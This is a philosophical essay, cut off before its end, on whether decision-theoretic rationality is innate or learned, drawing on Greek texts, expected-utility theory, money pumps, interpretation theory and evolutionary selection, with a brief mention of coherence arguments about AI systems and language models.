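# Is Decision-Theoretic Rationality a Natural Trait of Agents or a Learned Skill?

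## What it would mean for rationality to be a trait or a skill

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Game theory extends the study to situations where the result for each agent depends on what all of them do. Theorists in both fields usually assume decision-theoretic rationality, meaning that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, given her beliefs and preferences. In games, she also takes account of what she can expect the other players to do. The assumption puts no limit on what she may want. In that respect it resembles the older and looser idea of instrumental rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are.

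The origin of such a competence is a separate question. On some views it is a natural trait, which agents have without instruction because agency requires it or because selection or normal development produces it. On others it is a learned skill, which people acquire through practice, feedback or teaching, and which they can have to different degrees or lack altogether. Whether these views conflict depends on what "natural" means.

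### The question in classical Athens

In *Memorabilia*, his recollections of Socrates, Xenophon reports a conversation about people who know what they ought to do and do the opposite. Socrates denies that such people are wise. He says that everyone chooses the available course that seems most to their own advantage, so those who take the wrong course must lack wisdom (3.9.4).

This sounds like a claim that humans simply do choose what they think is best. The historian Josiah Ober, in *The Greeks and the Rational*, finds a compressed theory of choice in the line, in which an agent with beliefs looks over a limited set of options, takes the one she expects to serve her best, and acts. But he cautions that people also act on impulse, and that their beliefs may come from emotion or illusion. The Greek may even mean that Socrates is describing only what people do if and when they deliberate beforehand.

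People can also be badly wrong about what is to their advantage. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates disputes the common opinion that people often know the better course but take the worse because pleasure overcomes them. He first gets agreement that things are good or bad only through the pleasure and pain they bring in the end. It follows that a man "overcome" by pleasure has accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good, and it is hard to see why anyone would do that knowingly. Socrates's explanation is that people misjudge pleasures and pains because these, like objects, look larger close up than far off. Suppose (the numbers are not Plato's) that an evening's drinking brings 3 units of pleasure and a hangover with 5 units of pain, but that the evening before, the hangover looks like only 2 units of pain. The drinker expects a net gain of 1 but ends up with a net loss of 2.

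The remedy, at 356–357, is an art of measurement, which would let a person judge the true size of near and distant things. Socrates says that lacking this art is ignorance, which Protagoras, Prodicus and Hippias profess to cure. All three were Sophists, intellectuals who taught for money.

A little later, at 358, Socrates adds that it is not in human nature to pursue what one thinks bad instead of the good. So Plato's Socrates holds both that people naturally pursue what seems best to them and that judging what is best takes an art. These claims are consistent because pursuing and judging are different things. The dialogue leaves open whether anyone can teach virtue as a whole, and by the end Socrates and Protagoras have each moved towards the other's starting position.

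Ober thinks that Greek intellectuals widely accepted something like this combination from the middle of the fifth century BCE. He argues that they identified instrumental rationality as a core human capacity that people could refine into a powerful tool for choosing under constraint and uncertainty. The Sophists promoted expert use of the tool as a specialised skill, while historians and philosophers worried about its misuse. Ober reads even the rare reasoning of Plato's true philosopher, who can tell which ends are objectively good, as extending the ordinary comparison of options rather than replacing it. His book draws largely on literary and philosophical texts, and it does not explore in detail how elite writing relates to the attitudes of ordinary citizens. The texts are therefore better evidence of how educated Greeks thought about choice than of how well Greeks in general chose.

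### Expected utility and coherent preferences

The modern version of Socrates' weighing has exact rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to that outcome. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a walk might put the probability of rain at 0.3.

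| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 7 |

Carrying it is worth 8 either way. Leaving it is worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. She should carry it. The verdict holds for her beliefs and her utilities only: with the same utilities, somebody who put the chance of rain below 0.2 should leave the umbrella at home. Nor does the verdict depend on the weather that actually arrives. If she leaves the umbrella behind and stays dry, she has made the worse choice and had good luck. (Xenophon's Socrates draws a similar line between hitting on the right thing by chance and doing something well after study and practice.)

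The numbers must show how far apart the outcomes are in value, as well as their order. If the value of getting wet rises from 0 to 4, the three outcomes keep their ranking, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected value of 8.2, which beats the 8 for carrying it. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using lotteries to set the distances between values. On a scale from 0 for wet to 10 for dry with free hands, a value of 8 for carrying the umbrella means that the walker would be indifferent between carrying it for certain and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst.

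This works only if her preferences are coherent, meaning that they satisfy the consistency conditions under which a utility function can describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that a utility function can represent a bare ranking of finitely many options if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, she finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A. For gambles, von Neumann and Morgenstern needed more, in particular an independence condition, which requires roughly that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still does after the same third gamble is mixed into both.

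The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. If she holds A, she will trade it for B, then trade B for C, and then pay a small sum to swap C for A. She ends up with A again but has less money, although each trade matched her preferences at the time. Few real people are this easy to exploit, but many choose somewhat inconsistently, and economists measure how consistent their choices are with scores from 0 to 1.

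Philosophers disagree about what utility is, and this affects what kind of skill rationality could be. Johanna Thoma's *Decision Theory* distinguishes realists, for whom utility is a psychological quantity such as strength of desire, from constructivists, for whom it is only a convenient way of representing preferences. On the realist view, an agent can have definite utilities and degrees of belief and still fail to maximise, much as a shopkeeper can know every price and add up the bill wrongly. On the constructivist view, that mistake is impossible, because an agent with coherent preferences maximises expected utility just by acting on them, and an agent with incoherent preferences has no utility function to maximise. A constructivist could still call it a skill to keep one's preferences coherent and stick to them, but that skill would not involve calculation.

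### Best responses and equilibrium

Other people are harder to plan for than rain, which falls or not whatever the walker expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes situations in which an agent's best action depends on what she expects others to do, while their best actions depend on what they expect of her. Strategic thinking is choosing in light of how others are likely to choose and respond. A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give the player a higher expected utility, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. In symbols, *uᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ\*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ\*)* for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *sᵢ*, where the starred terms are the equilibrium strategies and *s₋ᵢ\** are those of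 the other players.

Driving is a simple example. If everyone else keeps left, keeping left is the best response, so "everyone keeps left" is an equilibrium. "Everyone keeps right" is also an equilibrium. A visitor to Britain who believes that the British drive on the right might therefore drive on the right. Her choice is optimal given her belief, but the belief is false and she is likely to crash.

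According to the encyclopedia article *Game Theory*, each player in a Nash equilibrium acts optimally on her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. If play is not in equilibrium, at least one player has chosen badly or misperceived the situation. Equilibrium therefore requires accurate foresight as well as individually rational choices, and an agent might be good at one but poor at the other. The political scientist Michael Chwe uses the term "strategic cluelessness" for the conspicuous absence of strategic thinking where the situation calls for it.

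### Choosing well without reasoning

According to Thoma, expected utility theory traditionally requires agents to maximise their expected utility, "or act as if they did". An agent can meet the second condition without calculating anything. Suppose a walker takes an umbrella every day from October to March because her mother always did. On the day in the table she picks the option worth 8, though she has never thought about a probability. An observer who judges only the choice will call it rational. Herbert Simon distinguished substantive rationality, which concerns whether the choice itself was appropriate, from procedural rationality, which concerns whether the deliberation behind it was.

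Changing the odds is one way to find out which kind a person has. On an October day when the chance of rain is 0.1, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 9 and carrying it has 8. The habitual carrier still carries it, while someone who works out the choice can adjust. But explicit reasoning does not always lead to better choices. Thoma observes that expected utility could be the right standard for judging choices but a poor method for making them, if most people estimate expected utilities badly and do better with rules of thumb.

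As an extreme case, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article on rationality asks whether it makes sense to apply decision theory to slime mould, a brainless organism whose foraging biologists have studied as decision-making. Perhaps it does, if rationality requires only acting as if one were maximising utility. On that definition, the claim that rationality is widespread in nature is fairly easy to defend, but it is weaker than what most people have in mind when they call a person rational.

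A related distinction is between competence, what an agent is able to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. Linguists made the distinction familiar by separating a speaker's knowledge of her language from her slips of the tongue. Similarly, a tired accountant who adds a column wrongly still knows how to add. The October umbrella may be the opposite case, a correct performance without competence. Another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, on rivals to expected utility, notes that typical individuals do not conform to the theory, but this alone does not show that they are unable to.

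This defence is easy to abuse, because anyone who believes in natural rationality can blame every error on fatigue, distraction or a badly worded question, and then no experiment will ever count against the belief. To keep the claim testable, its defenders need to say beforehand what would make the errors go away, such as more time, higher stakes or plainer wording. If the errors persist under all those conditions and disappear only after instruction, the reasonable conclusion is that people lacked the competence and then learned it.

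### Four meanings of "natural"

People who call rationality natural may mean that agency requires it, that selection produced it, that it is innate, or that all normal adults have it, and different evidence bears on each claim.

The claim about agency is conceptual. Some philosophers, including Donald Davidson, have argued that we can attribute beliefs and desires to a creature only if we find its behaviour largely rational given them. If so, a wholly irrational agent is impossible. Evidence of human errors could not refute this directly, although it might limit how much rationality the argument can establish.

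The claim that selection produced rationality is a historical one, that evolution or market competition removed poor choosers and left better ones. It is true only if bad choices reduced their makers' chances of survival and more rational variants were available. The claim that rationality is innate is about individual development. A competence is innate if it develops from a person's biological endowment in any ordinary upbringing, without being taught.

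Universality is only a matter of how many people have a trait. It is also harder to establish than it looks because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, participants in studies of rationality are overwhelmingly Western, educated, and from rich industrial democracies, and there is evidence that this background affects characteristics such as attitudes to risk.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Almost all adults in a country with good schools can read, though nobody is born able to. Blood group B is innate, but most people don't have it. Selection can favour a capacity to learn over a finished competence, so rationality that evolved might still take each person years of feedback to develop. If agency requires some rationality, then every agent has some, including one who became an agent by learning.

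In Plato's dialogue, Protagoras argues that everyone has a share of civic virtue, but that people acquire it through teaching and effort. His evidence is that people rebuke those who lack it, which would be foolish if those people had no way to acquire it. He points out that nobody punishes people for being ugly or feeble, since these traits are due to nature or chance.

### The marks of a skill

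A skill improves with practice and varies between people. It may also work only within one domain, and someone who has it can use it badly. In *Memorabilia*, when someone asks Socrates whether courage is taught or natural, he answers that some souls are naturally braver than others, as some bodies are naturally stronger, but that everyone's courage grows with learning and practice. He then says that the same is true of all other human abilities, and that both talented and slow people have to practise whatever they want to excel in.

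He also clearly ties skill to particular domains. He says Thracians would not dare to fight Spartans with bronze shields and spears, and Spartans would be unwilling to fight Thracians with leather shields and javelins. On a ship, the owner obeys whoever knows how to sail it, and a sick person obeys whoever knows medicine. None of these examples suggests a general expertise that makes someone good at everything.

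Exercising a skill badly is different from not having it. A chess player who blunders away a rook is playing chess badly, whereas someone who has never learned the rules is not playing at all. Exercising a skill badly is also different from using it well for bad purposes, which is much of what worried the Greek critics of instrumental reasoning.

No single mark proves much. People vary in height, which is not a skill, and training improves running, although children learn to run without lessons. The most informative mark is probably confinement to a domain. If people chose well because they are agents, or because they have some general inborn faculty, we would expect them to choose well in unfamiliar tasks as well as familiar ones. Even this mark is not conclusive, because an innate ability can also be specialised, as face recognition may be.

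Rationality could therefore be partly a trait and partly a skill, which is close to what Plato's Socrates says. People might have an untaught tendency to take whatever looks best to them, but need practice to judge what is best, particularly when the consequences are distant or depend on other people. Stronger versions of the two views conflict. If agency or normal development guarantees that adults come close to maximising expected utility in all kinds of decisions, it cannot be true that most adults lack this competence until someone trains them.

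Ober asks whether people today are instrumentally rational "because we are human" or "because we are modern." He rejects the idea that rational choice is only a by-product of modern science and economic conditions. The Greek texts count against that idea, as do the comparable traditions he cites from ancient China and India. But an ancient competence need not be innate, since citizens of classical Athens could have learned a good deal about choosing from its markets, law courts, voting assembly or paid teachers of argument.

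## The view that anything counted as an agent must be largely rational

If rationality comes with agency, the Athenians did not need markets or law courts to acquire it, because anyone able to go to the market to buy fish would already have had most of it. Many philosophers accept some version of this view. Kirk Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, calls it the majority position. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, says that people typically treat rationality as a prerequisite for seeing a creature as having any mental states.

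### The argument from interpretation

Suppose a woman picks up an umbrella as she leaves the house. The obvious explanation is that she expects rain and wants to stay dry, but her action would make just as much sense if she wanted to get wet and believed that umbrellas attract rain. The rest of her behaviour rules out the second explanation, because she shuts the windows in a storm, complains about wet shoes, and leaves the umbrella at home when the sky is clear. We attribute to her the beliefs and desires that make sense of all her behaviour together, and anyone who infers an agent's goals from its behaviour does the same.

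The argument from interpretation turns this practice into a claim about what agents are:

1. An agent is something that acts on beliefs and desires.
2. An interpreter can attribute beliefs and desires to a creature only by finding a pattern in which most of its behaviour makes sense.
3. A creature whose behaviour fits no such pattern has no beliefs or desires.
4. So every agent is largely rational.

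Ludwig supports the claim about attribution by arguing that having one belief requires having many others. Someone who believes that there is a gun in the desk drawer must also believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers open, that desks are solid, and so on. If she believed none of this, we would have no reason to think that her belief was about a gun. Ludwig admits that this establishes only minimal coherence, and that an agent might still reason ineptly most of the time. To show that agents must be largely rational, he asks us to imagine a creature whose attitudes gradually become more incoherent. The further this goes, the less sure we are that the creature is an agent, although there is no exact point at which it stops being one, because "agent" is a vague word.

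The thought experiment makes it plausible that complete incoherence would destroy agency. It is a poor guide to how much coherence is enough.

### Davidson, Dennett and Lewis

Donald Davidson worked on decision theory early in his career. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes recalls that the two of them ran several experiments on decision making. Davidson's version of the argument is about speakers. He imagined a "radical interpreter", who shares no language or culture with the speaker and can rely only on what she observes. *Davidson on Rationality and Irrationality* (Gozzano, 1999) quotes a passage in which Davidson explains that she cannot understand what the speaker says without knowing what he believes, and cannot discover all his beliefs before she knows what he means, so she has to work out both at once.

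The principle of charity, which Davidson developed from a maxim about translation by W. V. Quine, makes this possible. Ludwig explains that it has two parts: the principle of coherence, under which the interpreter should find the speaker largely rational, and the principle of correspondence, under which she should take him to be responding largely correctly to the world around them.

Davidson accepted that people are sometimes irrational. His *Incoherence and Irrationality* concentrates on people who act, think or feel contrary to their own idea of what is reasonable. A smoker who concludes that he should stop and then lights a cigarette is an example. We can recognise his lapse only because the rest of his thinking makes enough sense for us to know what he concluded.

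Daniel Dennett starts from how we predict behaviour. We take the "intentional stance" towards something when we assume that it has the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses and history, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and then expect it to act rationally on them. This often works. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves by asking what would be sensible for Black, without knowing anything about its code. Dennett's standard is more demanding than Davidson's because he defines an intentional system as fully rational. He thinks that when a person falls short of this, no description of their beliefs is fully coherent.

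David Lewis's version, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), has the closest connection to decision theory. He supposes we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his constraints is that the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis regarded decision theory as a systematic statement of the core of our common-sense understanding of persons, so for him Karl has good reasons for an act roughly when it maximizes expected utility. Another constraint, his own principle of charity, is that we should ascribe to Karl the beliefs and desires we would have had with his evidence and upbringing, including any understandable mistakes.

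All three philosophers assume that an ideal interpreter could find out what an agent believes. This assumption justifies the third premise, which moves from what anyone could attribute to a creature to what the creature actually has. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour, whether or not the behaviour makes sense, can reject that premise. For example, a delirious man might have beliefs that nobody could ever work out from his behaviour.

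### Rational, or just like us?

In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stephen Stich (1985) attacks the claim about attribution. One of his main examples is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. In one version, the subject sees four cards with one half of each covered. Two cards show their left half, one with a circle and one without, and two show their right half, again one with a circle and one without. The subject must say which covered halves she needs to see to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right.

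She needs to uncover the card showing a circle on the left and the card showing no circle on the right, since only these could break the rule. Of 128 university students, 5 got this right. Most of the others chose both cards showing circles, or only the one showing a circle on the left. When the experimenters uncovered a card that subjects had not picked and it broke the rule, many agreed that the rule was false but still insisted that they had not needed to see that card.

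Stich argues that we have no trouble describing these people. They understand the question but have a false belief about which cards matter, and some of them defend it vigorously. Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981) with the example of a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter, and gives 11 cents change. The boy might have thought that 25 minus 12 is 11, that the coin was worth 23 cents, or that he had handed over 13 cents. Dennett argues that each explanation conflicts with other things the boy knows, so there may be no exact fact about what he believed. Dennett may be right about the source of the error, but the boy surely believed, falsely, that he had given the correct change.

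On Stich's own account, we can attribute beliefs and desires to a creature if it is similar to us in the relevant ways. We fail to make sense of its errors only when we cannot imagine making them ourselves. For Stich, this explains why a blatant contradiction usually means that we have misunderstood the speaker. He takes Davidson to agree with him on this point, and quotes Davidson's remark that a person whose beliefs I can identify must have "a pattern of beliefs much like mine".

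Ludwig replies that psychologists can identify mistakes in the selection task only because they already see the subjects as largely reasonable. The psychologists assume that subjects have understood the instructions and are choosing cards to answer the question. Following Ernest Sosa, he also compares calling people irrational because they fail to meet some standard of reasoning to saying that they can't see because their eyesight isn't superhuman.

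This is a good reply to anyone who says that the subjects are wholly irrational, but it does not refute Stich, who also expects most of their behaviour to make sense. The two accounts differ when interpreters share a mistake with the people they interpret. If similarity is what matters, the shared mistake will seem intelligible, and interpretation will guarantee only that agents are about as rational as their interpreters.

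Davidson tried to close the similar gap between having beliefs like ours and having true beliefs by imagining an omniscient interpreter. To understand us, the interpreter would have to share most of our beliefs. All of the interpreter's beliefs are true, so most of ours must be true too. Stich objects that this begs the question, because an omniscient being could interpret us only if most of our beliefs were true.

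### How little might be enough

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak argues that philosophers have set the standard for agency far too high. One such standard would require a rational agent to make sure that all her beliefs are consistent. Even 138 logically independent beliefs can be true or false in 2¹³⁸ combinations, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak calculates that a computer checking each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton could not finish in twenty billion years. Human beings have beliefs even though none of them could meet this standard.

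Cherniak proposes instead that an agent must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences open to her. She must also remove some of the inconsistencies in her beliefs and take some of the actions that seem appropriate given what she believes and wants. There is no particular inference that every agent must make. Following Cherniak, Stich suggests that we can imagine people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard.

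Ludwig doubts that this is coherent. These people would need our concepts to find our complex inferences easy, and nobody can have a concept without recognising the simplest inferences that depend on it. For example, someone who could not infer "it is wet" from "it is cold and wet" would not understand "and". This seems right, but it shows only that anyone with our concepts must recognise a few elementary inferences, none of which is a rule for combining probabilities with utilities.

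It seems that someone can violate quite a lot of decision theory and still be an agent. For a walker with the utilities of the earlier umbrella example, carrying an umbrella is worthwhile only if the chance of rain is above 0.2. If she treats every chance between 0.05 and 0.5 as "it might rain" and always takes the umbrella, she fails to maximise expected utility on days when the chance is between 0.05 and 0.2, but everyone understands what she is doing and why. Similarly, a person whose preferences among three holidays form a cycle is open to the money pump, but we do not doubt that she has preferences.

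### Cohen on competence and performance

*Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (Cohen 2008, first published in 1981) defends human rationality differently. L. Jonathan Cohen observes that the students who do badly in psychologists' experiments go on to run the institutions of modern civilisation. His main argument, which Stich sets out in detail, concerns how anyone could justify a standard of good reasoning.

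Cohen thinks that the evidence for a standard of correct reasoning must come from people's intuitions about particular inferences. A logician looks for the simplest set of principles that fits most of these intuitions. A psychologist who wants to describe people's competence, their underlying ability to reason, has to use the same intuitions in the same way and so will arrive at the same principles. Cohen concludes that the competence of normal adults must match the correct standard. He accepts that people make many errors, but he treats these as errors of performance, like slips of the tongue, rather than as evidence of a defective competence.

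*Reason and Rationality* presents the opposite interpretation of the experiments, that ordinary people lack the competence for many reasoning tasks and have to rely on simple rules of thumb.

Stich answers Cohen with the same comparison to grammar. A French speaker's linguistic competence differs from a Korean speaker's, so Stich sees no reason to assume that everyone has the same competence in reasoning. If people's competences differ, Cohen's method yields several standards, and Cohen has not explained which is correct. He could say that each person's standard is right for that person, or that the majority's is right for everyone, but either answer could make a plainly stupid inference correct.

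One of Stich's examples is regression to the mean. A student who gets an exceptionally high mark probably had some good luck, so we should expect her next mark to be closer to her average. Most people seem to ignore this, and many find it counter-intuitive when they first hear it. But sensible people distrust their intuition once they learn that statisticians reject it. Stich concludes that when we criticise someone's reasoning, we compare it with the considered judgement of experts.

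Edward Stein raises a related objection in *Without Good Reason* (1996). If we justify principles of reasoning only by fitting them to our intuitions, we may just be making our bad habits more consistent. If we also test the principles against what we know from mathematics, science and philosophy, they may well end up different from the reasoning competence we began with. Stein concludes that we need empirical research to find out whether people reason as they should, and that reflecting on where standards come from can't settle the question.

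Cohen's observation about students also fits the view that competence is learned, because courts, hospitals and engineering firms train recruits for years before relying on them. Stich thinks competence in reasoning is to a significant extent acquired, and that education and practice can improve it, much as a child from Liverpool can learn to talk like an Oxford don.

An experiment that Davidson ran with Merrill Carlsmith shows how hard it can be to tell a natural trait from a learned skill. Subjects chose between the same pairs of options over several sessions, with no payoff until the end, and their circular preferences gradually disappeared. Davidson thought the subjects had consistent values from the start and became better at expressing them. But practice could equally have made their preferences coherent.

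### Borg's defence

Emma Borg's *In Defence of Individual Rationality* (2022) defends the common-sense view that people generally do things for the reasons they have. Unlike Cohen, she examines the experiments one at a time, and she argues that many subjects gave sensible answers to the question as they understood it.

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Borg suggests that they hear "$1 more" as what they would still have to pay for the bat after buying the ball. In another puzzle, subjects read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about social justice. A majority judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank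 teller. But perhaps the subjects take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist.

Researchers can test explanations like these by rewording the question. Stich describes a study that gives some evidence against the explanation of the Linda answers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked one group how likely it was that a man with a certain profile was a lawyer, and another group how likely it was that he was a Republican lawyer. When the man seemed like a Republican but not much like a lawyer, the second group gave the higher probability. Each group saw only one description, so the contrast between the two cannot explain the result, but this also means that no individual subject contradicted herself.

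Borg also argues for a more relaxed standard, under which people are rational if they look for a good enough option, consider some of the evidence, and use a method of reasoning that suits the problem. For example, someone who has decided to buy a Honda may reasonably ignore advertisements for Toyotas and save her attention for something else. Borg allows for exceptions, including weakness of will, mental disorder and perhaps religious belief, because her claim is about typical actions.

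Most people may well be rational by this standard. But a person can meet it and still regularly fail to choose the option with the highest expected utility, so Borg's conclusion is compatible with the view that maximising it is a skill most people lack.

### The redescription problem

Borg also applies her approach to a medical example. More people accept an operation when told it has "an 80% chance of survival" than when told it has "a 20% chance of death". She argues that the descriptions convey different things, since a doctor who mentions survival sounds hopeful and one who mentions death sounds worried. If so, patients who respond differently to them are not being inconsistent.

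That may be a fair defence in this case. But if we may always describe options more finely, nobody will ever count as inconsistent. John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, but the circle disappears if the description of each option includes the alternative he turned down.

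| Choice | What Maurice takes | A finer description |
|---|---|---|
| Rome or the Alps | Rome | Rome, when he could have climbed |
| Home or Rome | Home | Home, when he could have seen Rome |
| Home or the Alps | The Alps | The Alps, when he could have stayed at home |

There are now six options instead of three, and each appears in only one choice. If we give a utility of 1 to the three Maurice takes and 0 to the three he turns down, he maximises utility every time. The same method works for any set of choices, including choices made by tossing a coin. It also makes the utilities useless for prediction. If someone offers Maurice all three holidays at once, those are new options again, and we have not assigned them utilities.

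Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice might be a good enough reason to distinguish two ways of staying at home, but the colour of the travel agent's tie would not be. This gives coherence some content again, but only by restricting what it is reasonable to care about, which decision theory alone does not do. Lewis's principle of charity, under which we should ascribe desires like ours to Karl, imposes a similar restriction. Once there is such a restriction, people can violate it, and we can no longer know in advance whether they do.

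### A standard that an agent can fail to meet

A related argument in Christine Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) is that a principle nobody could violate could not guide anybody, because it would never count against anything they were thinking of doing. Her example is Howard, a man in his thirties who needs a course of injections now to live past fifty, but refuses because he has a horror of injections. If whatever Howard does shows what he most wants, then he wants to avoid injections more than he wants to live, and he has taken the right means to his end. But on this view he would have taken the right means whatever he chose.

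If being an agent guaranteed perfect rationality, advice to be rational would be as pointless as advice to obey gravity. Korsgaard thinks that rational principles are part of what makes someone an agent, but that an agent can still fall short of them. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she explains this by comparing actions to houses. A house is for shelter, so one with a leaking roof is a bad house, but it is still a house.

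This leaves room for skill, since people can learn to build better houses. But it does not show that choosing better is a skill, because people can fall short for other reasons. Howard, for example, may know exactly what he ought to do but be too frightened to do it.

The argument from interpretation establishes that an agent must be modestly rational. She must recognise the simplest inferences that her concepts involve, respond to some plain evidence, and take some of the obvious means to her ends. If she speaks a language, she must also be able to make some sense of other people. Ludwig would require more, but his thought experiment does not show how much more. An agent can meet these modest requirements without having transitive preferences over everything, weighing small probabilities correctly, or foreseeing what a rival will do next. Chater suggests that logic and probability theory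 may be the products of a long history of public argument and refinement, rather than mechanisms built into the mind. If he is right, someone could meet every requirement that interpretation places on agents and still have to learn logic and probability theory from other people.

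## The view that selection pressure makes agents rational

An agent can get by with very little rationality and still count as an agent, but she may not do well. If her choices are inconsistent, she will sometimes give up things she values and get nothing in return. According to the selection argument, losses like these eventually make agents coherent. Evolution removes inconsistent choosers because they leave fewer offspring, competition removes them because they run out of money, and some agents correct themselves because they notice what their mistakes cost. (Milton Friedman used a similar argument about competition to defend models in which firms act as if they maximise profits.)

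Whether coherence is a natural trait or a learned skill depends on which of these processes produces it. If evolution does, coherence is a natural trait. If competition between firms does, the surviving firms may choose well without any firm having improved. But an agent who corrects herself after losing money has learned from experience, so her case supports the view that rationality is a learned skill at least as much as it supports the selection view.

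### How the money pump works

The standard example of such a loss is the money pump, the usual argument for transitivity. Suppose the agent starts with A and 10 coins, prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, and will pay 1 coin to swap what she has for something she prefers.

| Swap | What she holds | Coins left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 10 |
| A for C | C | 9 |
| C for B | B | 8 |
| B for A | A | 7 |

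She is 3 coins poorer, and the trader can go back to the first offer. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives an example of how someone might come to have such preferences. A dean offers a new recruit three contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, and assistant professor at $6,000. The recruit prefers one step up in rank to another $500, but prefers another $1,000 to two steps up. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract, and after three changes he has his original offer back and has lost $60.

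This money pump needs a trader who exploits the victim's circular preferences, a series of trades in the right order, and a victim who doesn't look ahead. Experimenters have run money pumps on people in laboratories, but someone with circular preferences among holidays may never meet a travel agent who can exploit them.

Foresight makes a difference because an agent who knows which offers are coming can reason backwards from the last one. She sees that if she holds B with 8 coins, she will swap it for A and have 7. So accepting the second swap would leave her with A and 7 coins, while refusing it would leave her with C and 9 coins. She prefers C, so she will refuse the second swap. She therefore accepts the first swap and stops there, having paid 1 coin for something she prefers to A.

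Gustafsson shows that a cleverer trader can exploit her anyway. She again starts with A, but the trader first offers to let her keep it for 1 coin. If she refuses, he offers her B for A, and if she refuses that too, he offers her C for A. Accepting any offer ends the trading. She knows she would accept C at the last stage, since she prefers it to A. At the second stage she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So her first choice is between paying a coin to keep A and ending up with B, and she prefers A even with a coin less. She pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

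Earlier money pumps that work against agents with foresight relied on the assumption that an agent would keep trusting her own rationality even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call this assumption implausible. The version with the payment first does not need it, because the trading ends as soon as the agent makes the choice she reaches by backward reasoning.

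This is a strong argument for Gustafsson's claim that cyclic preferences are irrational. For that claim, it is enough that the agent would lose in some possible situation. The selection argument also requires that the losses actually happen often and that they outweigh the burden of becoming coherent. An agent might also protect herself in some easier way, such as refusing to deal with strangers or making a plan and sticking to it. Gustafsson argues that sticking to a plan is not a rational way out for someone with cyclic preferences, but if it prevents the losses, selection will not remove the people who do it.

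The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the selection argument to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that advanced artificial systems able to modify themselves would make their preferences coherent, because incoherent preferences waste resources. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects, in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), that the theorems cited for this claim do not establish it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, shows how to represent an agent who satisfies their conditions, but does not imply that agents who violate them will lose anything. Money-pump arguments do concern such agents, but Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the pumps by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose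 between many pairs of outcomes, and found that the choices of larger models fitted a utility function better and contained fewer cycles. This suggests that coherence can increase without anyone exploiting its absence. But the models had to pick one outcome from each pair, so their answers are poor evidence about whether their preferences are complete, which is the condition Thornley doubts.

### What biological selection favours

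In *Meanings of Rationality* (2006), the zoologist Alex Kacelnik distinguishes three uses of the word "rational". Philosophers and psychologists usually call a belief or an action rational if it results from appropriate reasoning. Economists call choices rational if they are consistent in the way that maximising utility requires, however the chooser arrived at them. Biological rationality means behaving so as to maximise inclusive fitness in the circumstances in which the species evolved. (Inclusive fitness counts an animal's own reproduction and also its effects on the reproduction of its relatives.)

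Natural selection acts directly only on biological rationality, which is different from the economists' kind. In *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, a comment on work by Kacelnik and his colleagues, Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) agree that satisfying the axioms of economics is neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. It isn't sufficient because a bird that always preferred gravel to seeds and seeds to worms would be consistent but would starve. Consistency isn't necessary either, since a bird that sometimes tries a patch where it found little food last time will lose a few meals but will find out when the patch has improved.

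Some models even imply that the best possible forager would look inconsistent. John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston assume that an animal maximises its long-term rate of energy gain. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the further premises that the options available now indicate what will be available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle from the others.

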